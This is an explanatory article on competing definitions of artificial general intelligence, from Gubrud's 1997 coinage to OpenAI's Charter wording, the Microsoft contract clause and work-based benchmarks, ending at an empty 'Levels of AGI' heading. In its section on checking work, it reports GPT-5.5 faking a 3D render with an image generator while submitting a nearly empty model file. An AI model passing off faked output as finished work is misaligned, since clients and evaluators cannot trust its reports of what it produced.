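# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence: All Human Tasks, Economically Valuable Work and Emergent Capabilities

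## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems that would be capable of all or most kinds of human thinking, whereas ordinary AI systems handle one kind of problem. In a popular description, an AGI system performs all human tasks, does so at scale, and has emergent capabilities. The phrase "emergent capabilities" has several senses, but it usually refers to abilities that developers did not deliberately build in.

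This description appears to be a composite of common usages with no single author. For the "all tasks" part, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who wrote in 2025 that people often see AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. On emergence, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into "levels of AGI", observed that people typically tie AGI to capabilities that developers did not explicitly anticipate. "At scale" is the loosest of the three parts, since some speakers mean the size of the model and others mean the volume of work it does.

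Most written definitions are more modest. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI has instead defined AGI by economically valuable work since 2018. The wording matters more than it used to. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its new model Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser pointed out that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

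### A paper on war and a book title

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. Gubrud feared an arms race built on molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble weapons, and more copies of themselves, from raw materials. He thought advanced AI could lead to the same danger. He argued that people limited what industry and armies could do, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. Computers had multiplied the powers of engineers and commanders but had not removed that limit, because there had never been "a general replacement for the human brain".

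His definition follows from this worry. *Nanotechnology and International Security* uses the term for machines that "rival or surpass the human brain" in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious and might or might not be modelled on the brain. He cared about whether they could replace human brains in tasks ranging from organising a mine or a factory to flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

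The term then disappeared for about five years. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, brought it back without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and could not settle on a title. Their working title, "Real AI", implied that everyone else's AI was fake. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but chose it because the alternatives seemed worse.

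One of those alternatives was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel objected to it partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly insulting name for existing programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at what it was built to do. He also objected because philosophers already used the phrase in another sense. John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, while Goertzel wanted a term for what a machine can do. "General" was also attractive because it recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure.

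The new name was a reaction against narrow AI, the work on single well-defined problems that then filled computer science departments. AI was recovering from one of its periodic slumps, and Goertzel told Musser that anyone who even talked about building thinking machines risked being taken for a "nutcase". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he acknowledges that he wanted to attract money and collaborators for his own projects as well as to encourage the wider field. A first workshop followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008. He kept the conferences neutral between rival technical approaches so that logicians, neuroscientists and builders of learning machines could all attend. That policy probably helped the name spread, but it also let researchers adopt the name without agreeing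 on exactly what it covered.

### Breadth and level

A narrow system performs one bounded task, such as translating text or predicting the shape of a protein, and cannot apply what it has learned to anything else. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, distinguishes a general system by its ability to transfer competence: it learns new skills, reasons about unfamiliar situations and applies knowledge from one setting in another without retraining for each task.

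For most of the history of AI this contrast was easy to apply, because every working system was narrow. Large language models made it harder to apply. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next word in passages of text, adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that doing this seemingly narrow task well takes a grasp of grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that a model with both can respond to an open-ended set of requests. One model can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a short program without separate training for each.

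Much of the improvement in these models has come from making them bigger. Developers measure model scale by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or training compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training. METR credits the recent gains both to growth in these three and to better algorithms. Model scale describes how a system was made, whereas working at scale means doing a task cheaply, reliably and in large volume. A pocket calculator does arithmetic at scale with no training, and a very large model may be too expensive or too erratic to do any task at scale.

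The calculator also shows why breadth and level of skill are separate dimensions. It beats every human at long multiplication but can do nothing outside arithmetic. The first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything that someone could put into words. Morris and colleagues built a grid with generality on one axis and performance on the other. They rank the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman in the narrow column. They rank the chatbots of September 2023 as "emerging" in the general column. This is the lowest level for AI systems and means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. They left every higher cell in that column empty.

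Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because existing language models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in many languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but replied that a definition must also include a measure of performance, since a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct has breadth without enough depth. The two sides broadly agreed about what the models could do, so no experiment would settle their disagreement about whether the definition of AGI should require a level of skill. Agüera y Arcas now complains that the term has drifted, with many people using "AGI" for a machine that is superhuman as well as general.

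Breadth itself is less simple than the grid suggests. Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word, since no real intelligence will ever be totally general and each will solve some kinds of problem better than others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes even human competence as an adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks, and notes that people routinely fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. Researchers also mean different things by the word. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight notions of generality in the machine-learning literature. One is the variety of tasks a system performs. Another is its capacity to be trained for any task, whether or not it already performs many, and a third is success on material absent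 from the training data. A text-only language model might perform a wide variety of tasks and still fail a test of generality that counts kinds of input, such as images and sound.

### Five questions for any definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the result an "illusion of consensus" because the term is so familiar that people assume they share a meaning for it. One way past the illusion is to ask what a definition must specify before anyone can apply it to an actual machine. *The Relativity of AGI* finds that "human-level intelligence" comes with no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine different abilities into one verdict and no fixed budget of resources. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores families of AGI definitions on whether an outsider could use them to decide a claim, finds that definitions based on broad performance have similar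 gaps and do not address autonomy. These criticisms raise five questions: which tasks count, whom the system is compared with, how well it must do and on how many of the tasks, what resources and how much human help it may use, and what evidence would show that it had succeeded. If a definition doesn't answer one of these questions, it leaves the answer to whoever makes the claim.

Gubrud's 1997 sentence is a good place to try them because it is fairly concrete and he wrote it for a purpose. His tasks are the phases of industrial and military operations that need a human intelligence. That is a wide range, but it leaves out much of what people do, such as comforting a friend or making most kinds of art. It also leaves out physical skills, since Gubrud was interested in what the brain contributes to running a mine and assumed that other machines would do the digging. The set of tasks changes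 over time. Some work that needed a human intelligence in 1997, such as some routine inspection or clerical checking, no longer does, so a system built today would have to do somewhat different tasks from the ones he had in mind.

Gubrud's definition describes the comparator, the human or group of humans against whom the system is measured, only as "the human brain", without specifying whose. The choice matters because *Pathways to AGI* observes that people differ enormously in what they can do, and some discussions of AGI shift from comparison with one person to comparison with many people or all of humanity. Gubrud's examples suggest that the comparator is whoever would otherwise hold the job, such as a mine manager, a pilot or a staff officer. No single person could fill all those posts, so on this reading the definition requires more than any individual human brain can do.

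The threshold covers how well a system must do and on what share of the tasks. Oddly, the stricter-sounding standard, "rival or surpass", applies to the brain's complexity and speed, while for the tasks themselves a system need only be "usable". That will mean different things for a factory scheduler and a system that plans battles. "Essentially any phase" sets the share and leaves little room for averaging. A system that was brilliant at logistics but incompetent at flying would fall short, though it might pass under a definition that used an average score.

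Morris and colleagues object to the brain comparison because it concerns how a system works rather than what it can do, and modern language models perform well without learning in a human-like way. The objection is fair if Gubrud's definition is read literally. A machine simpler than the brain that could do every job he describes would not meet his definition, but it would pass the test in the lines that follow, where he says that what matters is whether such systems can take the brain's place. The speed condition excludes very little if it refers to components, since Gubrud's paper notes that electronic circuits already carried signals a million times faster than neurons.

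The sentence sets no limit on resources, so a system that needed its own power station to plan a single battle would satisfy it. The surrounding text shows that Gubrud had something much cheaper in mind, because he expected manufacturers to copy such machines in any number they could build, without the twenty years it takes to educate a person. He also pictured the machine with direct access to databases, fast processors and automated test benches, so the equipment counts as part of the system. The same issue now arises with the harness, the software that gives a model its task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. Someone has to decide whether a success with a particular harness counts as a success of the model. The sentence is clearer about autonomy. A replacement for a human brain cannot rely on a human brain to do the thinking, though in Gubrud's scenario people still give the order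 that starts the war machine.

Gubrud did not say what evidence would show that a system qualifies. His word "usable" indicates that a capable system would qualify before anyone put it to work. Morris and colleagues later argued for the same rule, because law and social custom can delay a machine's use for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Researchers usually test for capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems on equal terms. A benchmark result is only as general as its tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the party claiming success often chose them. IEEE adds that test material can leak into the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory. Even an honest tester would struggle to finish, because the set of tasks to check keeps growing, an objection that *AI Must Embrace Specialization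 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises against definitions based on performance.

For Gubrud's definition, factories and armies that visibly run without human minds would be evidence that avoids these problems. But this evidence would be of little use to him, because he was trying to warn governments about an arms race that would be well under way by the time they could observe such factories.

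## AGI as outperforming people at economically valuable work

Gubrud had the work of factories and armies in mind. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, considered the whole economy in its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Promises and money came to depend on this wording, though OpenAI has also used looser ones. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In a court filing against Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning work.

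The Charter itself promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. To know when the promise applies, someone has to decide what counts as success, and the eleven-word definition of AGI leaves much of that open.

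### The Charter definition phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system completes assignments without help, or that it also works out which assignments need doing. Suppose an accounting system closes a firm's books perfectly whenever a manager asks, but never notices that a supplier is overcharging unless told to check. It meets the first meaning but not the second, so it could not run the accounts department. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, wrote "automated systems" instead, which is a lower bar, since a washing machine is automated. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adapted the Charter's definition but left out autonomy to emphasise measurable performance on tasks over the pursuit of goals.

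The plural "systems" could refer to a collection or to each system individually. A thousand specialised programs, one reading X-rays, another drafting leases, and so on through most of the economy, could together outperform people at most work. They would amount to AGI if the definition covers collections, but not if each system has to meet the standard alone. The first reading is odd because it would apply the word "general" to a collection in which every program is specialised.

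"Outperform humans" doesn't specify whether the comparison is with a typical practitioner or the best one. A system that drafts contracts better than nine in ten lawyers, but worse than the leading specialists, outperforms only the typical lawyer. "Outperform" also seems to exclude ties. Sarma and colleagues require work "at or above human level", so a system that exactly matched people at everything would meet their definition but not the Charter's.

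Whether a system outperforms people at "most" economically valuable work depends on how the work is measured. Each kind of task can be counted equally, or weighted by the hours people spend on it or the wages they earn from it. "Most" then means that the tasks at which the system outperforms people make up more than half of the total weight. Suppose an office has ten kinds of task, and the system outperforms the staff at six routine kinds, which fill 30 of the office's 100 weekly hours and pay $20 an hour. The other four kinds fill 70 hours and pay $60 an hour. The system's share is 60% by kinds of task, 30% by hours and 12.5% by wages ($600 out of $4,800). The choice matters even more worldwide, because weighting by wages counts an hour of a Californian lawyer's time many times as heavily as an hour of a Bangladeshi garment worker's.

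"Economically valuable work" could mean all paid work or only work that can be done at a computer. A system that could do every office job but no physical work would meet the definition if only computer work counted. It might not if farming, building, cooking and cleaning also counted, especially if work were measured in hours. The Charter's text has no exemption for physical work, so the plain reading includes it. The text also doesn't specify which year's work counts. If jobs have changed since 2018, a system might outperform people at most of the work that employers paid for then but at much less of the work they pay for now.

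### The clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI put this definition into a contract as well as its mission statement, and loose wording can do more harm in a contract. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". The prefix mattered because, under one clause of the deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause through OpenAI's public statements.

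The 36-page contract later became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract repeated the Charter's definition but used the singular "a highly autonomous system", which rules out counting a collection of specialized systems as AGI. Microsoft's rights therefore depended on comparing one system with human workers across most of the economy, and there was no agreed method for doing so.

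A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold, which is easier to measure. The Information, a technology news site, reported the details in December 2024, drawing on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

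Other outlets summarised the report differently. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds the profits to the requirement of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work, so a system would need both. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* gives only the profits, which the model must actually generate. If regulators blocked the release of a system that could otherwise have earned $100 billion, the system could meet a condition about the ability to make profits but would fail one that required actual profits.

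In every version, the new test measured earning power. *Pathways to AGI* asks how an AGI would "generate" the profit, and notes that if profit from ordinary products counts, the threshold amounts to a waiting period. A company with a popular but unremarkable product could reach a fixed total by staying in business long enough. The sum seems to reflect what investors expected more than any estimate of machine ability. California Insider reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, disclosed at the Musk trial, put the target return on the company's $13 billion investment at $92 billion, with an extra 20% a year from 2025. Such an investor has good reason to want a profit test, since it stops a partner from declaring AGI before the investment has paid off.

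By 2025 the two companies disagreed about how close AGI was. According to OODA Loop's summary of a press report, OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that such a benchmark could be reached. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August of that year, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI signed another agreement that relied on the term two months later.

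OpenAI (2025) announced terms on 28 October under which it would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of verification, and now covered models built after AGI. Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft had won significant concessions, including a 27% stake worth about $135 billion.

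The announcement listed neither the panel's members nor their criterion for AGI, so it is unclear what they would have measured. The panel did reduce a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI at Microsoft's expense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a definition is less fit to serve as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict.

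In February 2026, after new funding and a partnership with Amazon had raised doubts about their arrangement, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Their statement did not include the definition, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the 2019 sentence, the reported profit test or some other wording was in force.

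Two months later the companies replaced the milestone with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the payments are 20 percent of revenue. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers that the AGI clause has ended, as does Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. The published terms support this inference, since each now depends on a date or an amount of money.

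Over seven years, the trigger changed from performance at work relative to people, to earning power (if the press reports are right), to a panel's verdict, and finally to fixed dates. The companies cited greater predictability as a reason for the last change, and they may also have had commercial motives unrelated to definitions. Still, they gave up on the Charter's wording despite having ample legal resources and a strong incentive to make it workable.

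### Tests built from paid work

Researchers have tried to measure AI performance at work directly. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval, named after gross domestic product, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. Brand and Burnham (2026) compare the two in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. The table combines their description with the scores that the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026.

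| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them for the test | Freelancers had already completed them for clients |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| Human graders | Choose between the AI's work and a professional's, or call a tie | Decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's |
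| Top score from human graders | 74% wins and ties (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, keeping those that involve much digital work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must use a price list and a set of health standards to prepare a quote for a prospective client. Scores have risen quickly. At the benchmark's launch in 2025, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reported that a high-effort version of GPT-5 matched or beat the professionals 40.6% of the time.

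GDPval results also depend on how ties are counted. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%. It therefore matched or exceeded people in 71% of comparisons, but its 50% win rate falls just short of the Charter's standard, which requires AGI to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work.

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a version of the benchmark with newer models, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates strength from head-to-head results. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. Brand and Burnham explain that in the version they examined, an AI model compared the outputs of other models with each other and saw no human work. Such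 ratings can rank models, but they can't show whether any of them outperforms a person. On a newer benchmark of business workflows from the software company Zapier, Artificial Analysis (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra first, at 69%.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has a stricter pass mark and messier outputs. It uses past projects supplied by 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's version with the original and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree 94.4% of the time. At launch in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The most common problem was amateurish quality, but the evaluators also found truncated videos, missing files, and houses whose design changed between views.

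The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. According to The Decoder, an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the testers finished.

This rise comes partly from better models and partly from the testers' improvements to the harness. Each system now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they improved. The spending limit rose from $30 per task to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Brand and Burnham note that the original runs had a one-hour limit and little relevant software, so the early scores probably understated what those models could do.

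Both benchmarks consist of economically valuable work, but the same model can score very differently on them. A medium-effort version of GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, while higher-effort versions scored above 70% on GDPval. The difference in effort can hardly explain most of that gap. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, whereas Remote Labor Index projects mostly require visual or audio work, a known weakness of current models. Neither benchmark is a random sample of the economy. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical labour, contact with clients and projects that take a long time to assess. A score above 50% on either benchmark would therefore not show that a system outperforms people at "most" work.

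### From sampled tasks to a whole job

Even a perfect score would not show that an employer could do without the worker. In both benchmarks, the AI receives one written brief, works alone and submits one result. Brand and Burnham contrast this with ordinary work, in which people find out what a client wants, settle the specification and respond to feedback over several exchanges. The brief also includes everything the task requires and little else, whereas an employee has to find the right file among many and remember company policy and earlier promises to the client.

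A third benchmark in their comparison, APEX-Agents, restores some of the clutter by having the AI work in a file system that includes duplicates and material from unrelated projects. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours on average. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. The clutter may not be the main reason for the low score, because the designers also revised the tasks to make them hard for AI models.

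The scores also leave out the work of checking. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and render it realistically. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had faked it with an image generator, and the 3D file held only crude, untextured shapes. A client would have to open the file in the right software to find out. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate this checking with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but like the AI workers, it was weak at operating professional software, so it missed faults that a person would catch. As long as this holds, people will have to spend some of the labour that AI saves in production on checking its work.

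Brand and Burnham expect systems with very high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. Workers would produce less by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and verifying. That would be a large change and could reduce the number of workers a firm needs, but the systems would not be taking over whole jobs. This is why *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats economic definitions as indeterminate until there is evidence that machines have substituted for labour.

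Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a test meant to provide that kind of evidence. In his "Economic Turing Test", described in *Pathways to AGI*, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. The test improves on the Charter by covering whole jobs and specifying the unit for measuring "most". However, employers hire for reasons other than performance, and in many jobs an AI applicant could not hide the lack of a body or a professional licence.

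### Arguments over the definition

The main argument for defining AGI by work is that work affects people and can be observed. Whether machines can do paid jobs better than people affects wages, tax revenue and employees' bargaining power, regardless of what goes on inside the machines. Payment is also some evidence that a task is worth doing, so using paid work helps avoid tests full of puzzles that nobody needs solved. Wages or hours also provide a common unit. An assessor can combine results for translation and bookkeeping, for example, by weighting each by the hours people spend on it.

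An obvious objection is that much of what people can do has no price. A nanny who reads a bedtime story does economically valuable work, but a parent who reads the same story may not, depending on whether "valuable" means that someone pays for it or that someone would. A defender can reply that most unpaid abilities have a paid counterpart. Nurses comfort people and teachers explain things, so a system that could do neither would also fail at some paid work. One could also value unpaid work at what it would cost to hire someone, though this works better for childcare than for friendship or working out how to live in a new city. The reply is weaker still because the definition requires a system to outperform people only at "most" economically valuable work, so a system could fail at all the caring professions and still qualify. This gap is tolerable for someone who wants early warning of economic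 disruption, but it is a serious fault for someone who wants "general" to mean what it seems to mean.

Critics also object that the definition mixes what a machine can do with what markets and laws allow. Suppose an AI system diagnoses illness better than doctors in a country where only a doctor may sign a diagnosis. Hospitals there go on employing doctors, and the system earns nothing. Sarma and colleagues offer a way to handle such cases by separating three stages: technical capability, deployment in workplaces, and the transformation of society. If "outperform" refers to technical capability, the system outperforms doctors whatever the law on signatures. The reported profit test did not fully separate the stages, because what a system can earn depends on its competitors, customers and regulators.

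Prices can still affect the result through the weights. If a profession restricts entry and its fees rise, its share of all wages may grow. A machine that cannot do that work is then further from outperforming people at "most" economically valuable work, even though the machine has not changed. Weighting by hours would reduce the problem, but it would treat an hour of surgery and an hour of shelf-stacking as equal.

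The list of valuable work also changes as machines take it over. When a machine learns to do a task cheaply, the price of the task usually falls and people move to work that the machine cannot do. If an economy has 100 hours of paid human work, machines might take over 60 of those hours by doing the work better. If the workers then find 60 hours of new work that machines do badly, people are again working 100 hours and the machines outperform them at none of it. Under a definition that counts only the work people currently do for pay, this could happen any number of times without machines reaching AGI. Counting the machines' work too does not help much if tasks are weighted by price, because cheap work carries little weight. Weighting by volume gives cheap work too much weight. Computers already do nearly all of the world's arithmetic, much of which clerks once did, and nobody regards that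 as AGI.

One answer is to fix the list at a date, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. Any claim to meet the Charter's definition could then be judged against the jobs, hours and wages of 2018. This standard would not change, but it would become outdated. By 2040, a system might outperform people at most of the work on the 2018 list but be unable to do most of the jobs that exist by then. Updating the list every few years would keep it relevant, but the standard would change with each update.

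Because of comparative advantage, people could keep their jobs even if AI systems did everything better, provided that computing power was scarce and had more profitable uses. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still pays the assistant to type, because an hour of her own time earns more in court. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, sets the rise in Remote Labor Index scores against the possible expansion of human comparative advantage. Defenders of the definition might accept that valuable work changes over time and take continued employment as evidence that machines do not yet outperform people at most of it, but high employment is compatible with AGI. The definition is therefore harder to check from economic statistics than they suggest, and checking it still requires direct comparisons between people and machines on a stated list of work.

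How easily people can move to other work depends partly on how AI improves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. If this continues, office workers may not be able to switch to a similar kind of text work that AI hasn't affected, the way a typist could once become a receptionist. But the researchers chose tasks that language models could plausibly address, so we can't infer from their result how much work will remain in nursing, building or repairs.

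## AGI as performing all human tasks

If AGI is defined as a system that matches or exceeds people at all tasks, someone has to decide what "all" includes and whether "people" means ordinary adults, the best in each field or the whole species. This definition seems not to need the list of paid work, the weights or the cut-off for "most" that the economic definition needs, because a system that can do everything passes on any list and with any weights.

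In 2025, Mustafa Suleyman described the common view of AGI as matching human performance at all tasks. *The Coming Wave*, the 2023 book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, instead required an AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans", a wording that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include in their collection of definitions. The 2025 version covers more tasks but does not require the AI to outperform the smartest humans. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has spoken in interviews of a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have.

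Other definitions don't require AGI to do all human tasks. Morris and colleagues credit Legg and Goertzel with defining AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Sarma and colleagues describe a much harder standard from recent forecasting models, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In conversation, people often define AGI as AI that can do "anything a person can do", which is ambiguous because it could mean the tasks one particular person can do or the much larger set of tasks that at least one person can do.

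### Hard cases for "all"

Taken literally, "all tasks" includes plumbing, nursing and football. Most written versions of the definition avoid this by mentioning only cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability adds to a system's generality but do not require it, noting that robots seem to lag behind software. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included one physical task, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, among the five he proposed in 2022 as a test of AGI. The other four were understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Marcus required success at only three of the five, so a system could pass without doing the physical task.

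It is hard to say where cognitive tasks end. An electrician who diagnoses a fault from the pattern of dead sockets is clearly thinking. When she threads a cable through a wall, she is using her hands, but her brain is guiding them. If guiding a body counts as cognitive, a system that could not steer a working robot would not qualify as AGI. If it doesn't count, "cognitive tasks" means roughly the tasks a person could do through a screen, which leaves out much of what human brains do. Morris and colleagues also allow that a system may need experience of the physical world to do well at some cognitive tasks. In that case, excluding physical tasks would relax the definition less than it appears to.

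Some tasks require being human. A machine cannot be somebody's grandmother, or sit on a jury where the law requires a citizen. A definition based on "all tasks" must exempt such cases, or no machine could ever meet it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which the research group AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, has a narrower exemption for tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans".

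The two exemptions can treat the same task differently. If neither law nor custom prevents a machine from keeping a dying patient company, the task counts under the narrower exemption. Under the wider one, much of it is excluded if the patient values the company because it is human. Teaching, therapy, politics and sport are also valued partly because people do them, so a generous reading of the wider exemption could remove a large part of human life from "all tasks".

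Hardly anyone can land an aircraft on a ship or prove an important theorem. The word "typically" in Legg and Goertzel's definition excludes such tasks, while "all human tasks" includes them because some humans do them. Hassabis has suggested asking whether a system that knew only early twentieth-century physics could arrive at general relativity. Einstein did, so a definition that covers all human tasks would require this of an AGI, even though almost no human could do it.

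### Whose performance counts

A typical adult is a low bar for specialised work. Most adults cannot read an X-ray, translate Hungarian or draft a will, so a system with slight ability in each would outperform them at all three without being competent enough to be hired for any. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a system only against adults who have the relevant skill, which in effect replaces the typical adult with a typical practitioner of each task. For example, they would compare a system's written English with that of literate, fluent speakers.

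Comparing a system with the best specialist in each field is far more demanding. No human has met this standard, because the best surgeon is not also the best tax lawyer. A system at the 90th percentile in every profession would fail too, despite being more versatile than anyone who has ever lived. The phrase "the smartest humans" is harder to apply, since it could mean the best person at each skill or a few brilliant people who may be bad at some skills, such as singing.

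People working together can do things that no individual can, such as designing and building a jet engine or running a national census. These tasks depend on division of labour and institutions as well as skill. A system might match the best specialist at every job in an airline, taken one at a time, and still be unable to run the airline. Running it also requires coordination, which is itself a job that human managers do, and the capacity to do a large amount of work at once.

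Machines can also be judged collectively, as on one reading of the Charter. The 2019 survey asked when machines would be "collectively able" to do the work. The hardest test compares one system with all of humanity, and the easiest compares all machines with one person.

Morris and colleagues ask whether the people being compared with AI should have tools, including ones that use AI, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology. This is sensible for deciding which cars to allow on the road, but the standard then rises as AI improves, because better tools improve human performance too. The 2019 survey avoided this problem by comparing machines with people paid to do the task in 2019.

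The main wordings differ in these respects as follows.

| Wording | Tasks | Comparator | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | People in general | Not stated |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | Cognitive skills | "The smartest humans" | All |
| Top human-Expert Dominating AI | Cognitive tasks | Best professionals | Virtually all |
| 2019 survey | Economically relevant tasks in a catalogue of occupations | Median person paid to do the task in 2019 | More than 90% |
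| AI Impacts surveys | Tasks in general | Human workers | All |

### Levels of AGI

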